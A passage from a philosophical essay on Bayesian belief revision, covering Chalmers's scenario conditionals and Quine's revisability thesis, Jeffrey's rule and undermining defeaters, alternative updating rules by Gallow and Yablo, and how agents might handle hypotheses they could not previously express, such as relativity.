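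A complete scenario may also have probability zero. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, every particular sequence of heads and tails has probability zero, although one of them will occur. A description of the whole world might well be that specific. The usual definition of P(S | D) then requires dividing zero by zero. One remedy is to treat conditional credences as basic instead of defining them by division. But if D has probability zero and the evidence doesn't change that, the agent's credence is 1 in both "if D, then S" and "if D, then not S", whatever S is. Both conditionals are then safe from revision, but we learn nothing about S from that. Only the conditional credence distinguishes them. On Chalmers's alternative definition of a sentence's intension, the intension of S is true at the scenario D describes if the ideal credence in S given D is high.

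The argument also starts from a high credence in S given D without showing that the agent ought to have it. The minimum therefore also applies to an agent that misjudges the scenario. If S is false in D, an agent that gives it 0.95 will keep that credence even after becoming certain of D, since D leaves nothing further to learn. Chalmers therefore relies on the credence the agent would have if it reasoned ideally. The description may be far too long for a real agent to take in, and the agent may change its mind simply by noticing a mistake in its reasoning.

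*Constructing the World, Chapter 7* considers calling a sentence strongly a priori if the ideal credence in it is 1 given every scenario, but raises a possible problem with scenarios that involve misleading evidence or a cognitive deficit. Suppose that, according to D, the agent's reasoning has become unreliable. If the agent supposes that D is true and works out that S follows, but should not trust that conclusion, its credence in S given D may fall short of 1 even when S is a truth of arithmetic. The agent could still be immune to a large loss of confidence, but not entitled to certainty.

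Finally, the words in D must keep their meaning, which leaves the same gap as in the method of asking speakers about possible cases. Chalmers cannot fill it by describing cases in the same vocabulary, because the answers would be trivial. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine made the related argument that more than one assignment of reference to a speaker's words will always fit everything the speaker is disposed to say. Chalmers regards Quine's argument as partly a response to Carnap.

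### What the immunity is worth

An agent could be sure of every scenario conditional and still have no idea whether it is raining. All its uncertainty about the world would be about which scenario is actual. If we group the scenarios so that the agent's credence in "Some cats are robots" is the same given any scenario in a group, its overall credence in the sentence is the average of these credences, weighted by how probable it considers each group.

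| Group of scenarios | Credence in the sentence, given the group | Credence in the group at first | After the robots come to light | After the agent finds that they are decades old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The creatures are animals | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| They have always been robots | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Robots replaced animals last week | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Overall credence in the sentence | | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

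The second column never changes, while the credence in the sentence rises from 0.03 to 0.81. Evidence can still affect that credence as much as it could before. The agent has only separated its opinions about the facts from its opinions about what to say given the facts. Assigning utilities to complete worlds separates values from facts in much the same way.

The scenario conditionals are counterexamples to the Bayesian version of Quine's claim, which covers every sentence. Quine himself may not have meant to deny that such sentences are safe from revision. He was writing about "our so-called knowledge or beliefs", and nobody has ever believed a sentence that describes a whole world. Donaldson points out that Chalmers draws his sentences from an idealized language in which a conjunction can be infinitely long. In the handout, Chalmers also uses the conditionals more constructively. If almost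 every ordinary sentence turned out to be revisable, then at worst few sentences would be analytic. He could still use the conditionals to define intensions, and so to say what ordinary words mean for a speaker.

### The base vocabulary

The choice of words in D matters. Donaldson imagines a speaker who believes, on good but misleading evidence, that groundhogs and woodchucks are different species, when they are the same. If we tell her that a field contains three woodchucks called Alfred, Beth and Charlie, she will apply "woodchuck" to all three, but if we call them groundhogs instead, she will apply it to none of them. Yet both descriptions seem to fit the same possible case. To get one answer per case, we need a standard way of describing cases. The description must be rich enough for an ideal reasoner to work out how to apply every other word, but it should not include all those words.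 "If D, then some cats are robots" would be safe but uninformative if D already contained "Some cats are robots."

Chalmers claims that a limited base vocabulary will do. For the actual world, he collects four kinds of truth and labels the collection PQTI:

- P contains the physical truths, from the laws and microscopic facts up to the sizes, shapes and movements of large objects.
- Q contains the truths about what it is like to be in various conscious states.
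- I contains the indexical truths, which locate the subject in space and time.
- T is a "that's all" clause, to the effect that P, Q and I leave nothing out.

His thesis of a priori scrutability is that, for every truth S, an ideal reasoner could know a priori that if PQTI, then S. To handle scenarios other than the actual one, he needs a generalized thesis that applies to every way the world might be that can't be ruled out a priori.

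Chalmers argues for the thesis partly by imagining a device called the Cosmoscope. It holds all the information in PQTI and can zoom in on any region of the world, use virtual reality to give the user any experience described in Q, mark the user's position, and simulate what would happen in other circumstances. A reasonably intelligent person could use it to find out who Jack the Ripper was. Since the device presents only what is in PQTI, Chalmers concludes that such a person could know that if PQTI, then Jack the Ripper was so-and-so. He argues separately for harder cases such as moral and mathematical truths.

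This does not yet show that anyone could know the conditional a priori, because the user might rely on background knowledge gained from experience. Chalmers removes this dependence with his Frontloading Principle, which says that if someone knows M with justification from evidence E, then she can know "if E, then M" with justification that does not depend on E. He argues that she could suspend judgment about E, suppose that E is true, reason her way to M, and conclude that if E, then M. If E is all of the Cosmoscope user's background evidence, the principle implies that she can know a priori that if E and PQTI, then S. But she could have recovered E from the Cosmoscope too, so E is redundant, and she can know a priori that if PQTI, then S.

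Donaldson finds the argument for the principle powerful but sees two ways to resist it. It may be impossible to suspend judgment about all of one's evidence at once, and some ways of gaining knowledge may not be available under a supposition. Chalmers replies in part that something like the principle underlies conditionalization. Donaldson thinks Chalmers is probably right, but adds that critics could adopt a rival formal theory that does not support the principle.

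The "that's all" clause, T, causes more specific trouble. The Cosmoscope displays no ghosts, but it doesn't show that there are none, since ghosts might be neither physical nor conscious. *Review of David Chalmers's Constructing the World* (deRosset 2015) explains how T fills this gap. A truth is positive if nothing one could conceivably add to the world would make it false. T guarantees that every positive truth follows a priori from P, Q and I. If there were ghosts, "There are ghosts" would be a positive truth, but it does not follow from P, Q and I, so there are no ghosts.

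deRosset argues that this method fails for temperature. Suppose we know a priori that temperature is whatever best plays a certain causal role, such as making things feel hot. In fact the average kinetic energy of molecules plays that role. But adding an undetected "caloric fluid" that played it better would make "temperature is molecular kinetic energy" false. The denial of that sentence is not positive either, because further additions to a world with caloric fluid could make the fluid an insignificant anomaly. So T cannot settle the question as it settled the one about ghosts. Scientists dismiss such fluids because they prefer simple explanations, and Chalmers holds that PQTI describes a simple world. deRosset replies that a world with some caloric fluid in it might be fairly simple too.

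DeRosset leaves open whether Chalmers could avoid the objection with a different "that's all" clause. If no such clause works, an ideal reasoner may have only a middling credence in some sentences given a scenario written in the base vocabulary. The two-case argument would still apply to those sentences, but the minimum it guarantees would be too low to count as immunity. Adding facts about caloric fluid to D would raise the minimum, but D would then already contain the answer the reasoner was supposed to work out.

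### Experience that changes how a concept applies

The two cases establish only that the agent's old credence in the scenario conditional, given E, is at least as high as its old credence in S given D. To conclude anything about the agent's credences after learning E, Chalmers needs CS, his rule that a rational agent conditionalizes on sentences that keep their content. Rupert (2016), in *Embodied Knowledge, Conceptual Change, and the A Priori*, attacks this step. He argues that anyone who has a high credence in any claim about a philosophical subject, such as causation or knowledge, given every possible body of evidence, could still live a life that leads her to reject the claim without being irrational or changing her concepts. On his view, she could not have foreseen this even from a complete description of that life.

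Living through the evidence could lower the agent's credence in S given D. If that credence fell from 0.95 to 0.30 while the agent's credence in D rose to 0.5, its credence in the scenario conditional would fall to 0.65, as it did when D was incomplete. Here D is complete, and the credence in the conditional falls because the agent has violated rigidity.

Rupert's evidence comes from cognitive science. In work by the psychologist Daniel Schwartz, people judged how far two glasses of water must tilt before the water begins to pour. The glasses were equally tall and filled to the same level, but one was wider than the other. Mental images built from spatial descriptions interfered with solving the problem. People's answers seemed to depend on unconscious expectations about forces, which come from handling things. Rupert infers that reading a full description of an experience does not give a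 person the skills that the experience itself would. Scientists depend on such skills when they apply models and design experiments, and for a follower of Quine, successful science is the best example of rationality. So Rupert concludes that changes of this kind need not be irrational.

Chalmers would say that such a person had acquired a new concept. This is his reply to the philosopher Laura Schroeter, who holds that people often discover only after the fact what kind of thing they were thinking about. She argues that Aristotle, for example, was talking about the same stuff as we are when he talked about water, even though he took it to be a basic configuration of prime matter. Rupert objects that if people had different concepts whenever they responded differently to evidence, hardly any two people would share a concept, and it would be hard to explain how they could disagree. Rupert prefers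 to count concepts by the mental symbols involved and the things they represent, both of which can stay the same while a person's skill in applying them changes. Rupert is also willing to let Chalmers count concepts his way, but then people change their concepts constantly without noticing, and whatever they know a priori concerns concepts they will soon abandon.

The glasses experiment is weaker evidence than this argument requires. A complete scenario already includes the angle at which each glass pours. Skill at predicting the angle helps a person judge which scenario is actual, but it doesn't affect what she should say once she is given the whole scenario. Rupert needs cases in which experience changes people's judgments about fully described situations, such as whether a person in a story knows something or merely has a true belief. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, whom Rupert quotes,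 suggests that two people who learned the word "know" through slightly different experiences might honestly disagree about such a case. That is plausible, but Rupert concedes that researchers have not yet shown that the findings extend to philosophical concepts.

Chalmers could also appeal to the virtual reality device in the Cosmoscope. An ideal reasoner could use it to rehearse the life that D describes, and so acquire the relevant skills before answering. But if her answer then differed from the one she would have given before the rehearsal, Chalmers would have to explain why the rehearsal revealed her concept's content instead of changing it. Otherwise he could not treat the later answer as the one her concept contained all along. Schroeter and Rupert deny that the concept already had any such content.

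Rattan (2014), in *Epistemological Semantics beyond Irrationality and Conceptual Change*, agrees with Chalmers that Quine's arguments do less lasting damage than many have thought, but disagrees about why. Rattan traces the error to "rational dispositionalism", on which a word's meaning for a speaker depends on how she would be disposed to apply it if she were rational. According to Rattan, a good answer to Quine must allow for more possibilities than irrationality and conceptual change. Chalmers can partly reply that his article does not require meaning to be built out of dispositions. It requires only that there are facts about how speakers should apply a word, which may hold because of what the word already means, and that we have some grasp of those facts. But this reply does not show that everyone who departs from her earlier dispositions is either irrational or using a new concept,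 which is the claim Rattan challenges.

### Deference to other speakers

Heck, in *Chalmers on Analyticity and A Priority*, accepts for the sake of argument that speakers have settled dispositions to accept or reject sentences, but argues that these dispositions make the wrong sentences immune to revision. Suppose you discover that most people reject "All bachelors are unmarried." They use "bachelor" for a man who is not in a mutually exclusive relationship, married or not, and dictionaries define the word that way. It would be rational for you to reject the sentence, as in Topey's vixen example, and your present credence in it given that evidence is already close to zero. So by Chalmers's test, rejecting the sentence would involve no conceptual change, and the standard example of an analytic sentence is not analytic.

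The two-case argument still holds, because it applies to whichever of S and "not S" has the high credence given D. If D is a complete scenario in which people use "bachelor" this way, the immune conditional is "if D, then not all bachelors are unmarried." But the example casts doubt on using such conditionals to say what "bachelor" means. Chalmers concedes that for many speakers the word has a partly deferential meaning, close to "whatever people around me call a bachelor", whereas he would not defer to anyone about his own use of "and". Heck doubts that such non-deferential uses are common and calls the victory over Quine "Pyrrhic". Philosophers who analyse knowledge hope to learn more than that it is what other people call "knowledge".

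A speaker could avoid deference by deciding to stick to her own definition whatever others say. Heck replies that stubborn philosophers could then make "All justified true beliefs are knowledge" analytic for themselves, despite the well-known counterexamples. Chalmers also cannot exclude scenarios in which the facts that fix a word's meaning are different. To do that, he would already need to know which facts those are, but he was trying to explain what a change of meaning is.

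Heck's last example is a word whose application is morally disputed. Noah Webster's 1828 dictionary defined marriage as the legal union of a man and a woman for life. Suppose D is a complete scenario that includes everything that has happened since, and S is "Some marriages are between two men." To know whether the conditional was immune for Webster, we need to know what credence an ideally rational Webster would have had in S given D. Heck thinks we cannot decide this without first taking a position on moral, political and even religious questions. Chalmers suspects that there are a priori truths in ethics, so he could reply that ideal moral reasoning would settle Webster's answer. But then anyone who wanted to give an agent the right conditional in 1828 would have had to do that reasoning correctly at the time. If they got it wrong, the agent would have kept the mistaken conditional through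 everything that happened afterwards, because the antecedent already included all of it.

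## The language in which evidence is stated

Anyone who writes a complete scenario must state the agent's evidence in some language. In the examples so far, E was an ordinary sentence such as "The alarm sounded." That sentence is about a metal detector, and the agent could be wrong about it, for example if the sound came from a passing car. In the two-case argument, the agent rules out every scenario whose record conflicts with E, which is rash if it may have misheard. A language for evidence that made such mistakes impossible would help.

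### Certainty at the bottom

Conditionalizing on E makes an agent certain of E, since P_new(E) = P_old(E | E) = 1, and further conditionalizing never lowers a credence of 1. When the metal detector went off, the cat-protecting agent's credence that it was carrying an animal fell from 0.96 to 0.40. Suppose the agent then discovers that the detector was silent and the noise came from the street. Its original credence in an animal, given a silent detector, was about 0.99 (0.94 / 0.95). But the agent now has credence 0 in "The detector was silent", so the formula for its new credence divides zero by zero. If a technician tells the agent that the detector was silent, the formula gives an answer, but the agent remains certain of the alarm and concludes that the technician is wrong.

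The philosopher C. I. Lewis thought that knowledge must rest on certainties, though not certainties about detectors. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), he argued that a claim can be probable only relative to some evidence. If that evidence is also only probable, it needs further evidence, and unless this ends in something certain, nothing is probable at all. For Lewis, the certainties are statements about how things appear, which make no claim about how they are. Someone who reports that she seems to hear an alarm may be lying, but on Lewis's view she can't be mistaken.

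An agent that followed Lewis would learn "I seem to hear an alarm" and give that sentence credence 1. Its credence that there is a real alarm could still fall when it learned about the noise in the street. For an artificial agent, the obvious counterparts to such sentences are reports of its raw sensor readings, and its objectives could be stated in the same terms. But conditionalization preserves the certainty forever, while Lewis's argument supports it only at the moment of the experience. By the next day, the agent has only a memory or a stored log of the experience, and either can be corrupted.

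Richard Jeffrey denied that uncertain beliefs must ultimately rest on certain ones. An agent's credences can obey every rule of probability even if only logical truths have credence 1. Lewis's regress arises only if each credence must be justified by a further sentence that the agent has already accepted. Jeffrey thought that experience could change credences directly, without first making the agent certain of any sentence.

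### Cloth by candlelight

In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) quotes Jeffrey's best-known example. Someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and gets the impression that it is green, though it might be blue or, very improbably, violet. To apply ordinary conditionalization, we would need a sentence that captures the exact quality of this impression, and the observer would need prior credences in each colour given that sentence. Jeffrey doubted that such a sentence was available and thought the best we could do was report how the experience changed the observer's credences.

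His rule takes these changed credences as its input. Let C1, C2 and so on be rival possibilities that cover every case, here the three colours. Then

P_new(S) = Σ P_old(S | Ci) × P_new(Ci).

Suppose the observer is a shopkeeper, S is "The cloth will sell tomorrow", and green cloth has been selling well. The colour credences below are Jeffrey's, but the credences about sales are invented.

| Colour | Credence before looking | Credence after looking | Credence in a sale, given the colour |
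|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The shopkeeper's credence in a sale was 0.24 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.44 before looking at the cloth by candlelight, and is 0.56 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.67 afterwards. The last column stays the same because the shopkeeper learned nothing from the look about how well each colour sells. This is rigidity again, applied to each colour instead of to a single sentence E. If one of the possibilities gets credence 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

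Jeffrey's rule also lets weak evidence have a weak effect. Yablo gives an example based on a remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. A man half remembers falling off a horse on his fifth birthday, though he may only be remembering his fear of falling. His initial credence that he fell is 0.10. As the memory sharpens, his credence that it is a memory of falling rises to 0.55, then 0.77, then 0.99. An agent who can only conditionalize on certainties must ignore the memory until that credence reaches 1, and then jump from 0.10 to certainty that he fell. If the man's credence that he fell, given that the memory is only of fear, is 0.20, Jeffrey's rule raises his overall credence that he fell to about 0.64, then 0.82, then 0.99.

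Jeffrey's rule does not determine whether the shopkeeper's 0.70 was a reasonable response to the candlelight. In *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning*, Miller separates learning into an exogenous revision, in which an experience changes a few credences in a way the rule does not govern, and an endogenous revision, in which the rule adjusts all the others to fit. Someone who saw violet cloth in broad daylight and came away 70% confident that it was green could therefore satisfy the rule. Jeffrey accepted this. In passages Yablo quotes, he holds that the stimulation of our senses is no more a reason for belief than an irritated nose is a reason for sneezing.

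### A red hat under a red light

*Commutativity or Holism?*, a 2009 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg, argues that giving up certainty does not make evidence easy to take back. Suppose an agent sees a hat that looks red and becomes confident that it is red. Later the agent learns that the room was lit by a red lamp. This discovery is an undermining defeater, which removes the reason for trusting the earlier experience without giving direct evidence about the hat's colour. The agent's confidence should drop, but Jeffrey's rule seems to prevent this.

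Let L be "The light is red." Before the agent looks, L is independent of the hat's colour, since knowing what lamp is in a room tells one nothing about the hats in it. So P_old(L | Ci) = P_old(L), whether Ci is "The hat is red" or "The hat is some other colour." If the agent now updates rigidly on the hat's colour, then

P_new(L) = Σ P_new(L | Ci) × P_new(Ci) = Σ P_old(L | Ci) × P_new(Ci) = P_old(L) × Σ P_new(Ci) = P_old(L).

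The second step uses rigidity, the third uses independence, and the last holds because the new credences in the Ci sum to 1. Since P_new(L | Ci) also equals P_old(L), the lamp and the hat remain independent after the update. Learning L then doesn't change the agent's confidence that the hat is red.

Suppose the agent's credence was 0.40 that the hat is red and 0.10 that the light is red. Looking at the hat raises the first credence to 0.80. In the table below, the middle column of figures comes from applying Jeffrey's rule to the hat's colour alone. The last column gives more sensible credences, which are explained after the table.

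| | Before looking | Rigid update on the hat's colour | More sensible credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red hat, red light | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Red hat, normal light | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Other hat, red light | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Other hat, normal light | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Credence that the hat is red | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The same, on learning that the light was red | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

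The two updates agree about the cases in which the hat is red. They differ in how they divide the remaining 0.20, the chance that the hat looked red but was not, between red and normal light. The rigid update keeps the old ratio of 1 to 9. The last column uses a ratio of 3 to 2, because a red lamp is a likely explanation when a hat looks red but isn't. If an agent with these credences then learns that the light was red, its credence that the hat is red returns to 0.40, as it should if everything looks red under that lamp.

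Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, objects that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to a set of possibilities for which rigidity clearly fails. Here the agent's credence in a red light, given that the hat is some other colour, ought to rise from 0.10 to 0.60. Miller concludes that if the agent treats the four combinations of hat and light as the possibilities, and the experience sets its credence in each, then Jeffrey's rule is consistent with undermining. The rule still preserves independence between each combination and any further sentence, but not between the hat's colour and the light's.

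Lewis would have reached the last column by ordinary conditionalization on "The hat looks red". The agent gets the same values this way if red hats always look red, every hat looks red under a red light, and about 7% of other hats look red under a normal light. The colors of the hat and the lamp are initially independent, but both affect how the hat looks. So the undermining problem does not arise for an agent that can state how things appear and be certain of it, though Jeffrey doubted that agents can do this.

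Miller admits that the repair has a drawback. The agent must settle how the hat's colour depends on the light when it chooses its four new credences, before it applies Jeffrey's rule, so the rule accommodates the effect of the red lamp but does not explain it. The number of combinations also grows quickly. The agent might later discover that it had taken a drug that distorts colours, or that it remembers colours badly, and ten such possibilities give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations.

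Weisberg's wider complaint was that Bayesian updating conflicts with holism, the view that the significance of an experience always depends on background assumptions. He also wanted the order in which evidence arrives not to matter. It does matter under the simplest form of Jeffrey's rule, because the latest look determines the final confidence. If one glance leaves the shopkeeper 70% confident that the cloth is green and a second leaves him 40% confident, he ends at 40%, but he would have ended at 70% had the glances come in the opposite order. The philosopher Hartry Field avoided this by giving each experience a fixed evidential weight that does not depend on prior opinions. But then a greenish impression supports green cloth as strongly for someone who suspects that the lamp is green as for someone who doesn't, which violates holism. Weisberg concluded that neither ordinary conditionalization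 nor Jeffrey's rule can meet both demands.

Changing the formalism may not remove the difficulty. Weisberg later argued that undermining is also a problem for ranking theory and Dempster-Shafer theory, two alternatives to probability for representing degrees of belief. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, replies that it is a problem for none of these theories. The figures for the hat support a qualified version of this reply. Jeffrey's rule can produce the right result, but only if the agent has already worked out by other means which beliefs the experience should affect.

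### Changing the rule

Gallow (2014), in *How to Learn From Theory-Dependent Evidence*, takes holism more seriously and proposes a new rule. On his diagnosis, an agent may be unsure what its evidence is, because that depends on which background theory is true. If the light is normal, the sight of the hat gives the agent the evidence that the hat is red. If the light is red, the agent learns only that the hat looks red. The agent works out what it would believe under each theory and averages the results, weighted by its credences in the theories:

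P_new(S) = Σ P_old(S | Ti and Ei) × P_old(Ti),

where Ei is the evidence the agent has if theory Ti is true. In the example, the agent's credence that the hat is red becomes 1 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.94. If it later learns that the light was red, it falls back to 0.40.

In this simple form, experience can never change the agent's credence in a background theory. Its credence in a red light stays at 0.10, even though a red light would make the hat look red. Gallow anticipates this problem and adds a factor for how well each theory predicted the evidence common to all the theories, here that the hat looks red. The agent then becomes more confident that the light is red, and its credence that the hat is red ends up below 0.94.

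Miller argues that even the amended rule is only a special case of Jeffrey's rule. It is also rigid and restricts the agent in ways that Jeffrey's rule does not. Suppose an agent thinks normal and red light are equally likely, and has a credence of 0.20 that the hat is red. The amended rule keeps the agent's final credence in a red hat below 0.60, however vivid the experience. Miller counts this as a defect, because some philosophers, following G. E. Moore, hold that experience can justify a person's confidence even if they haven't first ruled out that the experience is misleading. Others might welcome the limit, since a person who thinks the light is as likely red as not has good reason to doubt that a red-looking hat is red.

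His objection from the candlelight case is harder to answer. On Gallow's rule, all uncertainty about the evidence comes from uncertainty about background theories, so an agent that was certain about the lighting and its own eyesight would have to be certain of the colour too. But someone who knows that she has good eyes and is looking at cloth by a dim candle can still be unsure whether it is green. Gallow's rule therefore cannot represent the kind of case that led Jeffrey to stop requiring evidence to be certain.

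A different repair lets the agent be certain of its evidence and still withdraw it later. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability, published in 1933, allows for credences given sentences of probability zero. Suppose the agent that heard the alarm still has its original credence of 0.99 in an animal, given that the detector was silent. When it becomes certain that the detector was silent, it can adopt that figure instead of dividing zero by zero. But it must have kept the figure from before the alarm, because once it is certain that the alarm sounded, a conditional credence of 0.99, 0.50 or 0.01 would fit its other credences equally well. So this repair depends on extending rigidity to sentences that the agent has ruled out.

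The method works when the new evidence had probability zero, as when the agent becomes certain of something that contradicts what it learned before. It doesn't help with the red lamp. An agent that has conditionalized on "The hat is red" gives that sentence credence 1, but it still gives "The light is red" credence 0.10. Learning that the light is red is therefore an ordinary update, which cannot remove a certainty.

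Yablo questions rigidity, the assumption that learning E leaves credences conditional on E unchanged. Al and Betty each toss a coin, and an observer learns E, "Al's coin or Betty's coin landed heads." The chance of two heads was 1/4 and the chance of E was 3/4, so conditionalization gives a credence of 1/3 in two heads however she learns E. That is correct if she learns E from a sign saying that it is not the case that neither coin landed heads. But suppose she sees the left-hand coin land heads, cannot tell whose it is, and loses sight of the other coin while it is still in the air. The unseen coin has an even chance of heads, so her credence in two heads should be 1/2. Her credence in two heads given E has changed from 1/3 to 1/2, which rigidity forbids.

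Yablo's rule, active conditioning, averages over what the observation may have presented to the agent:

P_new(S) = Σ P_new(the observation presented m) × P_old(S | the observation presented m).

The observer thinks it equally likely that she saw Al's coin and that she saw Betty's. In either case her credence in two heads is 1/2, so the average is 1/2. The rule has the same form as Jeffrey's, but it averages over possibilities about what the observer was shown. It therefore requires rigidity for sentences about the observation but not for E.

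On this view, even logically equivalent sentences can be different evidence. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that his ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken." This is true in the same circumstances as "sprained", so conditionalizing on either sentence has the same effect. If a break was independent of a sprain and had a probability of 0.50, its probability stays at 0.50. But if the patient thinks the doctor is as likely to have detected a sprain and a break as only a sprain, active conditioning raises the probability of a break to 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.75.

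Bayesians will reply that neither agent updated on its total evidence. The patient learned which words the doctor used, and the observer learned that the left-hand coin landed heads. Yablo distrusts this reply because a sentence that recorded everything relevant about a learning episode would be bafflingly complex, and nobody has prior credences given such sentences. His objection fits the candlelight case but not the coins, where "The left-hand coin landed heads" is short and ordinary conditionalization on it gives the correct 1/2. The coin example shows only that E was a poor statement of what the observer learned, not that the rule for updating on E was wrong.

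### Whether the evidence must keep its meaning

*Constructing the World, Chapter 7* lists the objection that Chalmers's test for conceptual change in a sentence S works only if the evidence statement E keeps its meaning. If the words in E can change meaning unnoticed, a mismatch between the agent's old and new credences might result from a change in E, and the test would wrongly attribute it to S. One could test the words in E in the same way, but that would require further evidence, stated in words that could also change meaning.

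In *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, Chalmers answers that the agent only needs to receive the evidence it earlier supposed, and need not describe it with the same sentence. For example, the cat-protecting agent might suppose that the detector beeps and, on that supposition, form a credence of 0.40 that an animal is present. By the time the detector goes off, the agent may use "beep" only for high-pitched sounds and call this one a buzz. That doesn't matter as long as "beep" covered that sound when the agent made the supposition. The principle CS uses E only once, inside the earlier conditional credence, and requires only S to keep the same content.

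This reply is correct about CS, but it shifts the problem from the word to the evidence, because someone must now establish that the sound the agent heard is the evidence it had earlier supposed. That requires a fact about what "beep" meant at the earlier time, and Quine would not have granted that there is one. It also requires that the agent's evidence can stay the same when its opinions change. If Gallow is right that evidence depends on background theories, an agent that has changed its mind about the lighting may look at the same hat and receive different evidence from what it had supposed.

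The reply is also less effective once the evidence is uncertain. Jeffrey's rule multiplies an old credence given "The cloth is green" by a new credence in "The cloth is green," so the sentence has to mean the same thing at both times. Suppose the shopkeeper used to count teal as blue and now counts it as green, and that 0.10 of his credence of 0.25 in blue was credence in teal. His opinions about the cloth have not changed, and his credence in a sale is still 0.67. But he now reports 0.80 for green and 0.15 for blue, and Jeffrey's rule applied to those numbers gives 0.64 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.71.

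The test would then wrongly count his 0.67 as a sign that he is irrational or that he has changed what he means by "The cloth will sell tomorrow". One could avoid this mistake by attaching the credences of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to the colours as he used to classify them, but only if one already knew that "green" had changed its meaning.

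## Hypotheses that the agent's language could not express

The shopkeeper with the candle divided all his credence among green, blue and violet. If the cloth was grey, neither conditionalization nor Jeffrey's rule could have led him to conclude that, because both rules only move credence among possibilities the agent already has. He could easily have added grey to his list, but an agent has no words for adding a theory that nobody has formulated.

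### Mercury before relativity

By the 1890s, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit rotates around the Sun by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Some suspected unseen matter near the Sun, such as a small planet. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested instead that gravity weakens slightly faster than the square of the distance. Suppose an astronomer in 1900 divides all her credence between these explanations, with 0.60 in unseen matter and 0.40 in Hall's law. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, explains the discrepancy without either.

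Let R be general relativity. The other two hypotheses already account for all the astronomer's credence, so if he assigns R a credence, it is 0. Conditionalization keeps it there, since P(R and E) can't exceed P(R). More realistically, he has never thought of R and so assigns it no credence, not even 0, in which case the formula for P(R | E) can't be applied.

In *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Meacham considers the reply that conditionalization describes ideal agents, who are aware of every possible theory. An agent with a credence in every complete scenario would have had one in relativity. But the astronomer obeys the rules of probability and updates correctly, so it is hard to say what he did wrong. If his ignorance is a mistake, conditionalization requires him to keep it rather than correct it.

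### None of the above

In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed that scientists reserve some credence for a catch-all hypothesis, that none of the theories anyone has formulated is true. Suppose the astronomer assigns 0.50 to unseen matter, 0.30 to Hall's law and 0.20 to the catch-all. He is no longer certain that one of the two known theories is right, and he can take the credence for a new theory from the 0.20.

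However, he also has to update the catch-all. Suppose a search during a solar eclipse finds no matter near the Sun. He can estimate how probable this was on each known theory, say 0.10 if there is unseen matter and 0.90 if Hall is right. Its probability given the catch-all is an average over all the theories that nobody has thought of:

P(E | catch-all) = Σ P(E | Ti) × P(Ti | catch-all).

He cannot list these theories, so he can calculate neither factor. Two guesses lead to quite different results.

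| | Before the search | After, if P(E given catch-all) = 0.90 | After, if P(E given catch-all) = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen matter | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Hall's law | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| None of the above | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The guess even determines whether the search counts for or against the catch-all, but the odds between the two known theories are 5 to 27 in both columns. Scientists can therefore compare the theories they have without deciding how probable each one is overall, so Shimony avoided giving the catch-all a definite probability.

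When somebody formulates relativity, the astronomer can give it some of the catch-all's credence, perhaps 0.15 of the 0.20, and leave the other two credences unchanged. The philosopher of science John Earman objected in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that later theories would start with less and less credence. If each new theory takes three quarters of what remains, the next gets 0.0375 and the one after that about 0.009. Evidence against the known theories could replenish the catch-all, but the amount depends on the probability of that evidence given the catch-all, which nobody can calculate.

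The meaning of the catch-all also changes when a hypothesis is added to the list. In 1900 "none of the above" covered relativity, but it no longer does once relativity is on the list. So if the astronomer's credence in that sentence falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the fall is not a change of opinion about the planets.

### Keeping the old ratios

An agent with no catch-all needs some other rule for making room. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose one for agents who become aware of new possibilities. The new possibility takes credence from all the old ones in proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same. If the astronomer starts with 0.60 and 0.40 and gives relativity 0.20, the old hypotheses share the remaining 0.80:

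- Unseen matter: 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48
- Hall's law: 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32
- Relativity: 0.20

The odds between the old hypotheses are still 3 to 2. If he later ruled relativity out, conditionalization would return their probabilities to 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60 and 0.32 / 0.80 = 0.40, which is why the rule is called reverse Bayesianism.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from an agent's choices. They define a state as an assignment of one possible consequence to each available act. With two acts and two consequences, there are four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine. If it discovers a third act instead, there are eight, because each old state splits in two, one for each possible consequence of the new act.

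An agent may also discover that an act can have a consequence it had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that spread yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but assigned zero credence to a connection between them. Conditionalization could never have raised that credence, but reverse Bayesianism allows it to rise.

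The central axiom for new consequences requires that if two acts have the same results in all the new states, the agent's preference between them does not change. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility, this implies that the old ratios stay fixed. But any reason to doubt that the ratios should stay fixed is also a reason to doubt the axiom.

The theory doesn't determine whether relativity should get 0.20 or 0.02. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine the prior either. The comparison is fair, but an ordinary Bayesian agent needs a prior only once, whereas this agent needs a further number at every discovery. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalize the theory to cases in which discovering a new consequence also rules out some of the old states.

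### A party that changes the odds

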